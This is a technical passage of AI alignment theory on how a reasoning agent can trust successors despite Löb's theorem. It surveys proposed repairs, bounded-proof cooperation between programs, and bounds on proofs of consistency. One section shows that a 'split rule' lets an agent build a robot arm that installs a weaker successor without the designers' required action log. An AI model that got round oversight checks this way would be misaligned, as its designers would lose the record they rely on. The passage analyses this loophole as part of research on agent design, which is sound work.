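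This split rule avoids the obstacle because the agent only has to establish that the copy has a proof that writing these numbers leads to G, which it can do by reading the copy's code. It no longer has to infer from this that writing these numbers does lead to G. Every generation can use T, and if T is sound, every generation will follow the rule and every outside action will have the promised result.

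The designers have moved their trust in T from the agent's theory to its rule of action. The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* similarly argues that no agent can justify its own system of reasoning from first principles, and that people reason anyway because they believe, outside the system, that it works. An agent could likewise believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound. It would then accept a subordinate's proofs for the same reason it accepts its own, and the obstacle would disappear.

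A critic in the post's comments asks what the agent does with this belief. If the agent reasons with it, the belief becomes an extra axiom and makes the agent's system stronger. The agent can then trust successors that use the original logic, but not successors that share the extra belief, so any successor it trusts must use a weaker system than its own. If the agent doesn't reason with the belief, the belief doesn't affect what it does. The post's author replies that the subordinate's other beliefs don't matter as long as the agent accepts only proofs in the original logic. That is a good answer for a subordinate that supplies proofs, but it doesn't cover one that must decide whether to build its own successor, because that decision needs the extra belief, which the original logic can't supply. To remove the obstacle, the belief has to change the conditions under which the agent acts, and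 the split rule is one specific way to do that.

The split rule fails because an agent that is part of the world has no clear boundary between rewriting itself and acting on the world. Suppose the agent can build a robot arm that plugs into its circuit board and installs a new program. Building the arm is an action on the world, but it results in a rewrite. The agent can therefore choose which test applies to a rewrite, and each test allows some rewrites that the other forbids.

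- The agent may approve a faster proof checker as a direct rewrite. If the arm would install exactly the same program, the agent has to prove that this leads to G or the default outcome. It then meets the Löbian obstacle and must refuse.
- The designers may have added a condition to the test for rewriting, for example that the new program must keep a log of its actions. The arm could install a program with a weaker theory and no log. T can prove that the weaker theory is sound, so the agent can prove that this program leads to G or the default outcome. The outside test approves the arm, and the log is gone.

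The second case can occur without a wish to evade the rule, because a search for actions that pass the outside test may find the arm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *naturalistic principle* excludes such designs by requiring an agent to judge processes inside itself by the same standard as processes elsewhere in its environment. The split rule also doesn't help with a copy that runs on a separate machine, since building one is an outside action.

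It also does not prevent procrastination. An agent that carries on unchanged counts as rewriting itself into an identical program, and an identical program always follows the same pair of tests. An agent that may either press the button or carry on can therefore carry on forever, without having to prove, even mistakenly, that someone will press the button.

### Assertibility in place of truth

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) also changes the conditions for acting, but gives the agent a new concept to reason with. It begins with a machine that may perform an action once it has established some sentence A. If an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of A, the machine must still check the proof line by line before acting. The machine may also work out on its own that a proof of A exists, but if the proof is too long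 to ever write out, the machine can't act on A.

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let the machine act when it has proved "A is provable" as well as when it has proved A. The machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. A proof of either half would let it act, but the rule doesn't cover a proof of the combined sentence. Ignoring every mention of provability would be too permissive. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. If we delete the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

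Weaver's solution adds a predicate for *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible, roughly, if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The agent may infer from A that A is assertible, but no axiom lets it infer A from "A is assertible". The extended theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, including those about assertibility, and that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because assertibility is not the same as truth.

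The machine then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which "A is assertible" justifies any action that A would justify. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine concludes that A is assertible and acts. It can do the same with "A is true or A is provable", since each half implies that A is assertible. It can also act on a general claim when it has proved only that each instance is provable. Weaver proves that if the starting theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, so the rule is safe to follow for sentences of arithmetic.

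The theory omits the inference from assertible to true, which the agent makes only through its actions. Weaver also drops, for statements about assertibility, the law that every statement is either true or not true. Consider a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the inference from true to assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. If the agent could then assume that L is either assertible or not, Weaver shows that in both cases it would have to affirm that a contradiction is assertible. Dropping the law prevents the agent from making that assumption.

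Weaver's first suggestion is to forbid the second agent from acting at all, so that it serves only as an assistant. The parent can then judge its reports one at a time, which it can't do with a copy that acts by itself. For an agent that rewrites itself, the rule could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Both versions keep the parent in charge of every action, which defeats much of the purpose of having a successor.

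His second suggestion does let the copy act. All the agents use the same theory, to which he adds an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms that make each constant 1 greater than the next. The first agent acts if it has proved that its action makes G assertible "κ₁ times over", which means assertibly assertible and so on, with κ₁ repetitions. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions. Since the second agent will act only on a proof with κ₂ repetitions, the first can add one for its own trust in that proof. This gives κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ repetitions, so the first agent may build the second.

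No actual natural numbers can satisfy these axioms, because the list would have to decrease forever. The theory is still consistent if the theory it extends is, because any proof mentions only finitely many of the constants. For example, if a proof uses κ₁ to κ₁₀, they can stand for 10 down to 1. Weaver says Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repairs have "a nonstandard flavor" and that this is probably unavoidable given how they pose the problem of delegated action.

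Weaver's argument lets the agents procrastinate, although he doesn't discuss the button. The first agent has to show that the second will take some action, and building a third agent counts as an action. Each agent can therefore justify building the next, and a chain in which no agent ever presses the button satisfies the rule at every step.

### Weaker arithmetic and weaker introspection

Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic. Starting in the 1990s, the computer scientist Dan Willard built theories that can do slightly less arithmetic than this and can prove their own consistency. The theories in one family have an axiom that any two numbers have a sum, but they can't prove that any two numbers have a product. They can still express multiplication as a relation between three numbers. Each theory can prove that it is consistent with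 respect to a particular style of proof.

The result shows that an agent has to give up only a little arithmetic to prove its own consistency, but that arithmetic is important for a parent. Ordinary arguments about what a program will do, including those about codes of formulas and proofs, use multiplication freely. Consistency is also weaker than the soundness schema. It would be enough for a goal of avoidance if the agent could also prove that its theory verifies every counterexample by calculation, but that proof uses the kind of arithmetic that Willard's theories lack. His work concerns what a theory can prove about itself and has no rule for actions or successors.

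*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) weakens what an agent knows about its own knowledge instead of weakening arithmetic. In the usual logics of knowledge, an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. This corresponds to T proving □A → □□A, which the proof of Löb's theorem needs. These logics also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows everything, including contradictions.

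Ahrenbach keeps the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true, but drops the assumption that an agent knows what it knows. Similarly, his agents have consistent beliefs but don't always believe that they hold them. In the stronger of his two logics, an agent that believes something doesn't also believe that it doesn't know it. In the weaker one, an agent that believes something doesn't know that it doesn't know it. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic.

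This isn't enough to make the logics safe for agents that consider sentences about themselves. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that a simpler argument leads to a contradiction. Like Reinhardt's argument about machines that know their own code, it uses a sentence D equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true and the agent would not know it, so the logic proves D. But both of Ahrenbach's logics have a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows D, which contradicts D. The argument never uses the assumption that Ahrenbach dropped. His logics are consistent as long as they contain no sentence like D, but he wants them to apply to agents that can form such sentences.

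An agent that relies on proofs couldn't adopt the idea directly, because □A → □□A is a theorem for a theory as strong as PA rather than an optional axiom. Ahrenbach's logics also cover only knowledge and belief, not how a copy acts.

### The repairs against the four requirements

The table shows how far each repair meets the four requirements that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set, and whether it allows endless delay. No repair can fully meet the requirement of coherent general belief, so that column lists partial versions of it.

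| Repair | Unending trust | Coherent general belief | Trust in its own code | Equal trust in an outside machine | Endless delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending theories | Yes, but every theory proves something false | For claims whose instances the next theory proves | If the later self uses the next theory | Yes | Allowed |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals of avoidance or with a deadline | If κ > 0, and then for κ − 1 | Once a tick has passed | Yes, once a tick has passed | Blocked |
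| Fallenstein's series of sound theories | Yes, for goals of avoidance | For "never" claims that the next theory proves | If the later self uses the next theory | Yes | Blocked |
| Split rule | For rewrites only | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Assertibility, with an assistant that only proves theorems | Does not cover copies that act | As a reason for acting | For one stated claim at a time | For one stated claim at a time | Does not arise |
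| Assertibility, with constants κ₁, κ₂ and so on | Yes | Needs a further extension of the rule | If the later self uses the next constant | Yes | Allowed |
| Willard's theories | Do not cover copies that act | No | Consistency only | Consistency only | Does not arise |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Do not cover copies that act | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Does not arise |

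## Whether a limit on proof length removes the obstacle

All the repairs so far are for agents that accept proofs of any length. A real copy has limited memory, so it can only check and act on proofs up to some length, such as a million symbols. Löb's theorem covers proofs of every length, but the copy's parent needs to trust only proofs within that limit. Limiting proof length might therefore remove the obstacle.

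For any single limit on proof length, the obstacle disappears in the sense that the proof the parent agent needs exists, but it returns if the parent wants one argument that works for every limit.

### Proofs about short proofs

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures proof length in characters, because a proof with few lines is useless if one line is too long to fit on any computer. The k in □ₖφ is therefore a number of characters. To keep the count realistic, Critch writes numbers in binary, so one million takes 20 symbols instead of the million S's and a 0 needed in PA. Critch also lets proofs define abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear in full only once.

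The proof of Löb's theorem relies on T being able to prove that a proof exists. When proof length is limited, the length of this second proof matters. Critch bounds it with a *proof-expansion function*, written 𝓔. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then □ₖφ has a proof of at most 𝓔(k) symbols, and T can prove this. For example, suppose 2 + 6 = 8 has a proof of 300 symbols and 𝓔(300) is 15,000. Then T can show in at most 15,000 symbols that the shorter proof exists, by writing out that proof's code and checking it line by line.

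Critch expects 𝓔(k) to grow in proportion to k for practical theorem provers, because codes for formulas and lists need only be a constant factor longer than the originals, and checking a line mostly means comparing it with earlier lines. This comparison takes work proportional to the lines' length if the proof indicates which lines to compare. Critch's theorem also allows for faster growth.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

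Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a limit on proof length for each k. Suppose T proves, by a single argument covering every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Critch's *parametric bounded Löb theorem* then implies that there is a threshold k̂ such that T proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

The theorem requires f to grow fast enough. If 𝓔(k) is proportional to k, then f(k) must grow faster than every multiple of log k, which is about the number of binary digits in k. The budgets f(k) = k and f(k) = √k grow fast enough, but f(k) = 100 × log k does not. The theorem still applies if the assumption about p fails for small k, provided T can prove that the assumption holds for all large enough k.

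The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but also tracks proof lengths. Let f(k) = k, and suppose 𝓔(k) is proportional to k. The argument needs two smaller limits on proof length, and s = √k and r = k^(3/4) are sufficient. When k is a trillion, r is a billion, s is a million and log k is about 40. Given the assumption in line 6, T proves each line below for all sufficiently large k.

| Line | Formula | Grounds |
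|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)) | Choice of ψ, by self-reference |
| 2 | The left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof whose length is at most a multiple of log k. | One fixed proof covers all k, and applying it to a particular k means writing k down. |
| 3 | □ₛψ(k) → (□ᵣ□ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k)) | Joining the three proofs takes s + r symbols plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k. |
| 4 | □ₛψ(k) → □ᵣ□ₛψ(k) | 𝓔(s) is less than r. |
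| 5 | □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ₖp(k) → p(k) | **Assumption** |
| 7 | □ₛψ(k) → p(k) | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ(k) | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ₛψ(k) | One fixed proof of line 8 covers all k, and applying it to a particular k takes fewer than s symbols. |
| 10 | p(k) | Lines 7 and 9 |

All these lengths fit when k is above the threshold k̂. When k is a trillion, line 4 holds if proving that a proof exists takes at most 1,000 times as many symbols as the proof itself. Line 9 holds if the general proof of line 8 takes less than about half a million symbols, since Critch estimates that applying it to a particular number can double its length.

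Line 9 is also why the assumption must come from a single argument. The proof of line 8 is then one fixed text whose length stays the same as k grows, so s eventually exceeds that length.

### One argument for every budget

Suppose a parent could prove by one argument that, for every k, whatever T proves in at most k symbols is true. The argument would cover 0 = 1, so by Critch's theorem T would prove 0 = 1. Therefore, no consistent theory can contain such an argument. Löb's original theorem already implies this, because every proof has some finite length.

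The bounded theorem gives a stronger result when the statement depends on the budget, as statements about a copy usually do. Let p(k) be "if the copy with budget k writes 3 and 5, then G". Suppose the parent could prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. For large k, T would then prove p(k), and the proof would fit easily within the copy's budget.

The parent's argument must work for any suggester, including one that looks first for a proof about 3 and 5. With that suggester, the copy finds the proof, writes 3 and 5 and misses the goal. T can verify this run by calculation and so refute p(k), which makes T inconsistent.

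The result is the same if the parent trusts only proofs of up to √k symbols and the copy is limited to proofs of that length. The theorem rules out any limit above a fixed multiple of log k, and just writing a statement that contains k in binary takes about log k symbols.

### A single budget

These results don't rule out trusting one copy with one budget, such as k = one million symbols. For each string, T can prove that if the string is a proof of φ, then φ. Only finitely many strings fit within the budget, so T can go through them all and prove □ₖφ → φ. The numbers the copy acts on must fit in the proof, so it can act on only finitely many pairs, and finitely many such results cover everything it might do.

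The missing step in the parent's argument can therefore be proved in the parent's own theory, without an added axiom or a weaker successor. The theory is strong enough, but a parent with a fixed budget may lack the computation to find the proof. No computer could check every string of a million symbols, so the method is useful only if much shorter proofs exist. Critch's theorem doesn't rule them out, but they can't all be instances of one general proof. At a fixed k, the proof of line 6 may be longer than s symbols, in which case line 9 fails and no contradiction follows.

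### Agents that cooperate because they can prove it

The assumption of Critch's theorem leads to a contradiction when p(k) is false, but a programmer can also use the theorem constructively by writing an agent that makes the assumption true.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a program one more point than cooperating, whatever its opponent does. In the version studied here, each program reads the other's source code before choosing.

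Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe an agent called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. No physical machine can run FairBot, because it would have to consider proofs of every length. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, goes through every string of up to k symbols:

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
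    if proof_search(k, "opponent cooperates with FairBot_k"):
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this rule DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The program is now also known as DupocBot. If the program's theory is sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

For large k, FairBotₖ cooperates with an exact copy of itself. This is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one would expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% answered that both would defect. To show that they cooperate, let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy".

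1. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds one, because it tries every string of that length.
2. Having found it, FairBotₖ cooperates, so p(k) is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the program's code and hold for every k, so T proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) by one argument.
4. By Critch's theorem, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
5. The proof for a particular k takes only a multiple of log k symbols, so for large k it fits within the budget. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

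The proof avoids an endless regress by using the sentence ψ(k) instead of following the copy's search step by step. Here, ψ(k) amounts to "if this sentence has a short proof, the two programs cooperate".

Step 3 has the same form as the statement the parent could not prove in the register world. FairBotₖ satisfies it because finding the proof causes the cooperation that the proof predicts. In the register world, finding a proof that writing 3 and 5 leads to G would not make 3 × 5 equal 12.

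A self-fulfilling proof can also produce a bad result. Critch and colleagues reverse the rule to get CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two exact copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot seems the friendlier program and never defects against an opponent that cooperates. The proof is the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

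These programs search for proofs by checking strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't affect the result. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. In 2022 they conjectured that two such programs could be made to cooperate on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem. An untrusted suggester could supply the proof, but step 1 fails if the suggester might miss a proof that exists. The designers would have to guarantee that it suggests at least this one.

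### Comparing source text

A simpler program cooperates if its opponent's source text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Moshe Tennenholtz each described such a program. The program can reproduce its own text for the comparison the way a self-printing program does. The comparison takes time proportional to the length of the text and needs no proof.

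Comparing the programs' text fails as soon as the text changes. In Critch's example, adding a comment to the copy or rewriting it in another programming language makes the original defect against it, even though the copy behaves the same. Text comparison is therefore useless to an agent that wants to build an improved successor. Barasz and colleagues consider adding a list of approved programs, but someone outside the program would have to do all the reasoning about which programs belong on it.

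Proof-based cooperation still works despite such changes. Critch proves that two different programs cooperate if each always cooperates when there is a short enough proof that the other will. Each program's limit on proof length must include an allowance that grows somewhat faster than the length of the other's code, and both limits must exceed a threshold.

The programs don't need to use the same theory. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". Both theories prove everything that PA proves, and PA can prove that the two programs cooperate.

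### A machine-checked version

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for a specific theory, with the proof checked in Lean. The theory is PA plus names for the two actions and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Proof length is the number of symbols in the proof. The full development has about 159,000 lines. AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months, from definitions and statements the researchers designed.

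Critch's theorem rests on four assumptions about the proof system. For their theory, Duclaux and colleagues prove two of them, do without the third and weaken the fourth:

| Critch's assumption | In the concrete theory |
|---|---|
| The theory can express every computable function. | True, because it contains PA |
| Writing the number k takes a multiple of log k symbols. | True, because it writes numbers in binary |
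| Proofs may use abbreviations. | Not needed |
| Proving that a proof exists takes length proportional to that proof. | Replaced by a proven bound that grows as the 16th power of the length |

The last row accounts for about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough.

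But even (log k)¹⁶ exceeds k for every budget k from 3 to more than 10³² symbols, so this bound alone can't guarantee cooperation for any budget a real machine could have. The true expansion may be much smaller than the bound. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold for k exists but don't calculate it, so it is still unknown whether two copies of DupocBot with a budget of, say, a billion symbols would cooperate.

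Some of their other results hold for every budget, including the outcome when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged throughout. In this theory, exchanging the action names turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. Soundness rules this out, so both searches fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

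The formal work also exposed a mistake. Critch and colleagues had proposed an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. If a short proof exists that the agent will defect, then "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is provable too, because its first half is false. The agent finds that proof and defects. Critch's theorem then implies that it does defect. The copy in the register world also relies on "if" statements, but it avoids this problem because it performs the same action that its proof is about, which makes the first half of the statement true.

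### Cooperation without a shared goal

A proof that a copy will cooperate might look like a proof that it shares its parent's goal. But DupocBot cooperates with programs that have little in common with it:

| DupocBot's opponent | What the opponent does | Outcome | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperates if it proves DupocBot will | Both cooperate | Above a threshold |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Both cooperate | Above a threshold |
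| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do to CooperateBot | Both cooperate | Above a threshold |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Both defect | All |
| CupodBot | Defects if it proves DupocBot will | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | All |
| CupodTrollBot | Defects only against CupodBot | CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot's choice is unknown | Unknown for large budgets |

The last opponent cooperates with DupocBot only because it searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot and finds none. To prove that this opponent cooperates, DupocBot has to prove within k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

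None of these programs refers to the points in the game. If mutual cooperation instead cost each side $1,000, two copies of DupocBot would still cooperate. In the original game, the two programs cooperate even though the players' goals conflict, since each player wants points for itself and would gain by defecting against a cooperator.

The proof also covers only one choice against one opponent. CooperateBot passes DupocBot's test, but it would also cooperate with DefectBot and get nothing. Barasz and colleagues add a second test in an agent called PrudentBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because this amounts to proving its own consistency. The second test therefore requires a stronger theory,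 and PrudentBot uses PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent".

A limited version of PrudentBot can't solve the problem by moving to a stronger theory, the way the unlimited version does. Each of its searches uses the same theory and a budget of k symbols. Whether two copies cooperate depends on whether k symbols are enough to prove that a search of this size fails, and Duclaux and colleagues leave that question open.

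A parent needs a guarantee about every action the copy might take in every situation it might face. Predicting one choice provides that guarantee only if the copy makes just one choice, as in the original register task.

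## What it costs to trust a copy's proofs up to a given length

A parent's theory can justify trusting a copy that has a fixed limit on proof length. The remaining question is how short that justification can be. Logicians have studied a simpler version of this question since the 1970s, in which the parent only wants to know that no short proof reaches a contradiction.

### Ruling out short contradictions

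Let T be a consistent theory such as PA, and let Con(n) be the statement "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols". These statements express *finitistic consistency*, since each concerns only finitely many strings. By Gödel's second theorem, T can't prove Con(n) for all n at once. But it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by listing the strings of up to n symbols and showing that none is a proof of 0 = 1.

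A proof that lists every string up to the length limit and checks each one is far too long to write. *Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent?*, a 2017 post on a theory of computation blog, considers a limit of one million bits, which would cover every proof that most people ever read. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

A reader replied that the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák had already found much shorter proofs. His method shows that every line of a short proof is true, without looking at the proofs one by one. Arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given depth, which is the number of connectives and quantifiers nested inside one another. Logicians call this a *partial truth definition*. No formula in a proof of n symbols has a depth greater than n, so a definition up to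 depth n is enough. As Pudlák explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998), T can then argue as follows:

1. Every axiom of depth at most n is true, and every rule of proof leads from true formulas to true formulas.
2. A proof with no symbols contains no false formula.
3. If no proof of up to x symbols contains a false formula, then no proof of up to x + 1 symbols does.
4. Applying line 3 n times shows that no proof of up to n symbols contains a false formula.
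5. The formula 0 = 1 is false, so no proof of up to n symbols contains it.

The truth definition must also stay short. The natural definition builds truth at each depth from truth at the depth below. For example, "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true. This uses the previous definition twice, so writing it out in full doubles the length at every level, and a definition for depth 40 would contain about a trillion copies of the simplest one. Pudlák uses an equivalent form that contains the previous definition only once, so the length no longer doubles. The whole argument then has *polynomial* length, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

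Each n needs its own truth definition, because no single definition works for every depth. This is why the method doesn't give T a single proof of its own consistency.

### The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák

Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that T can't rule out short contradictions too cheaply. The argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence δ(n) equivalent to "this sentence has no proof in T of at most n symbols":

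1. Suppose T proved δ(n) in at most n symbols. T could then also prove that such a proof exists, in at most 𝓔(n) symbols, where 𝓔 is the proof-expansion function from Critch's theorem.
2. These two proofs contradict each other, so T would have a contradiction of roughly n + 𝓔(n) symbols.
3. T is consistent, so δ(n) has no proof of at most n symbols. It is therefore true, and any proof of it is longer than n.
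4. T can reproduce the reasoning in lines 1 and 2 with few symbols. A proof that T has no contradiction of up to roughly n + 𝓔(n) symbols therefore needs only a short addition to become a proof of δ(n), so it must itself have almost n symbols.

The result depends on how much proofs expand. If 𝓔(n) is about n², ruling out contradictions of up to N symbols takes a proof of at least about √N symbols. If 𝓔(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expects for practical theorem provers, the proof must be at least a fixed fraction of N. With the 16th-power bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their theory, the argument gives a lower bound of only about six symbols when N is a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

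| Result | Shortest proof of Con(n) in T | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1979 | At least n^ε for large n, for some ε above 0 that depends on T | T is consistent and contains some basic arithmetic, and a program can recognise its axioms quickly |
| Pudlák, 1986 | At most a fixed power of n | T has finitely many axioms and can code any finite list of its objects as one object, or is PA, ZF or another theory with axiom schemas of a suitable form |
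| Pudlák, 1987 | At least a fixed multiple of n/(log n)² | As for Friedman's bound, and proofs may name an object once they have shown that it exists |
| Pudlák, 1987 | At most a fixed multiple of n | T has finitely many axioms and can code lists, and proofs may name objects in the same way |

A truth definition for formulas of depth d, with the proofs of its basic properties, takes about d² symbols. Any proof of a contradiction in n symbols has a counterpart whose formulas have depth of only about √n, so d can be about √n and the last bound is proportional to n.

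The upper bounds' conditions on the axioms matter. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) shows that if one of its conjectures is right, any theory of the kind it considers has an extension that can't prove its own Con(n) in polynomial length. The extension uses an artificial, infinite list of axioms, each ruling out one particular proof of a contradiction in another theory.

These bounds describe how proof length grows, but they don't give the length for a million symbols, because nobody has worked out usable constants. Friedman tried to obtain explicit numbers in 1979. In *Goedel's Second*, a later message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he described their status as "rather unclear" and called the matter important future research.

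### From consistency to truth

Besides consistency, a parent needs □ₙφ → φ, which means that if the copy's theory proves φ in at most n symbols, then φ is true. For example, φ might be "if the copy writes 3 and 5, then G".

Pudlák states his upper bounds only for contradictions, but line 4 of his argument covers every formula in a short proof. To get □ₙφ → φ, the parent changes only the last line. If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then φ is true according to the partial definition of truth. Being true under that definition is equivalent to φ itself, so φ follows. The polynomial upper bound therefore also applies whenever φ is short enough to appear in such a proof. The linear bound is less certain because it relies on rewriting proofs so that their formulas have little depth. Pudlák does this for conclusions of fixed size, but a statement about a copy may contain the copy's whole program.

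Friedman's lower bound applies to proofs of □ₙφ → φ only for some statements φ. If φ is "3 × 5 = 12", the parent can refute φ in a few lines, so it can conclude from □ₙφ → φ that φ has no proof of n symbols or fewer. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof of a contradiction in slightly fewer than n symbols would give a proof of φ within the limit. The parent has therefore ruled out such contradictions, and its proof must be at least as long as Friedman's bound requires. But if φ is "2 + 6 = 8", the parent can prove φ directly and ignore the copy's proofs.

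The statements a parent wants to prove about a copy fall between these cases. If the parent finds a short proof that the copy never writes 3 and 5, it also has a short proof of "if the copy writes 3 and 5, then G". This is probably rare for a copy with a complicated suggester, but no published theorem gives a lower bound on proof length for statements of this kind. The nearest result concerns a single principle that covers every claim of the form "some string of limited length passes this quick test". Pudlák shows that this principle implies Con(n) by a short proof, so Friedman's bound applies to it too, possibly with a smaller exponent.

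If the parent tries to avoid the question by proving that the copy's search for a harmful proof will fail, that proof may have to be longer than the search's own limit, as Duclaux and colleagues show. Their AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Its theory is sound, so it can't find one, and it defects. Any proof that the search fails and AntiBot defects must be longer than k symbols, because otherwise the search would have found it.

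### A budget over generations

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs a proof of 10n symbols to show that proofs of up to n symbols can be trusted. A parent that can write 10¹² symbols can then vouch for a copy that accepts proofs of up to 10¹¹ symbols. The copy must approve its own successor with a proof within that limit, so the successor's limit is 10¹⁰ symbols. After twelve generations, the limit is one symbol.

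A chain becomes useless well before that. The proof about the small kernel xv6 ran to 1.6 million lines, so an agent limited to a million symbols could verify little of interest. The table starts from 10¹² symbols and shows how the assumed cost affects the chain:

| Cost of vouching for n symbols | First copy's limit | Second copy's limit | Generations with a limit of at least a million |
|---|---|---|---|
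| 1.01n | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 1,388 |
| 2n | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 19 |
| 10n | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | 6 |
| 100n | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 3 |
| n² | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1 |

The known bounds don't show that the limit has to shrink from parent to copy. They allow for a proof of Con(n) in n/2 symbols, and a parent could then vouch for a copy with twice its own limit. Duclaux and colleagues call it an open question whether their theory can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. If proving Con(n) took exactly n symbols, the parent would still need room for the part of its proof about the copy's code. If that part took a million symbols, the limit would fall by a million each generation, and a chain starting from 10¹² would last a million generations.

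Nobody has published a theorem about such a chain of agents. The bounds concern what a theory can prove about its own proofs. Extending them to a parent's complete argument, including the parts about the copy's code and its later successors, is an inference, and so is every number in the table.

Giving each copy better hardware doesn't restore the limit. If the parent has vouched only for proofs of up to 10¹¹ symbols, a copy with ten times the memory can find and check those proofs faster, but the parent's argument doesn't cover anything the copy does based on a longer one. The parent could instead write "use all available memory" into the copy's program. If it knows how much memory there will be, it has to do the work of vouching for proofs of that size in advance. If it doesn't know, it needs a single argument that covers every possible limit, which Critch's theorem rules out.

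The designers, who are outside the chain, could multiply the limit by ten after each generation. This would cancel the tenfold reduction, and every copy could accept proofs of up to 10¹² symbols. But the parent would have vouched only for proofs up to a tenth of that length, so trust in longer proofs would have to come from the designers.

### Paying with strength instead

The same statements have very short proofs in a slightly stronger theory. If the parent's theory has the extra axiom that T is consistent, that one sentence covers Con(n) for every n. Proving a particular case only requires substituting n, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log n, the number of binary digits in n. For a trillion, that is 40 digits. If the parent's theory contains the soundness schema for T, the corresponding statements about truth have equally short proofs, apart from the symbols needed to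 write φ. A parent with this schema doesn't need to limit the length of the copy's proofs.

Pudlák proves that proofs can be much shorter in the stronger theory. Let f be any increasing function computed by a program that T can prove always finishes, and suppose T can verify f's values with short proofs. Then proving Con(f(n)) still takes only about log n symbols in the stronger theory, but in T it takes at least some fixed power of f(n). If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the proof length in T grows exponentially with n.

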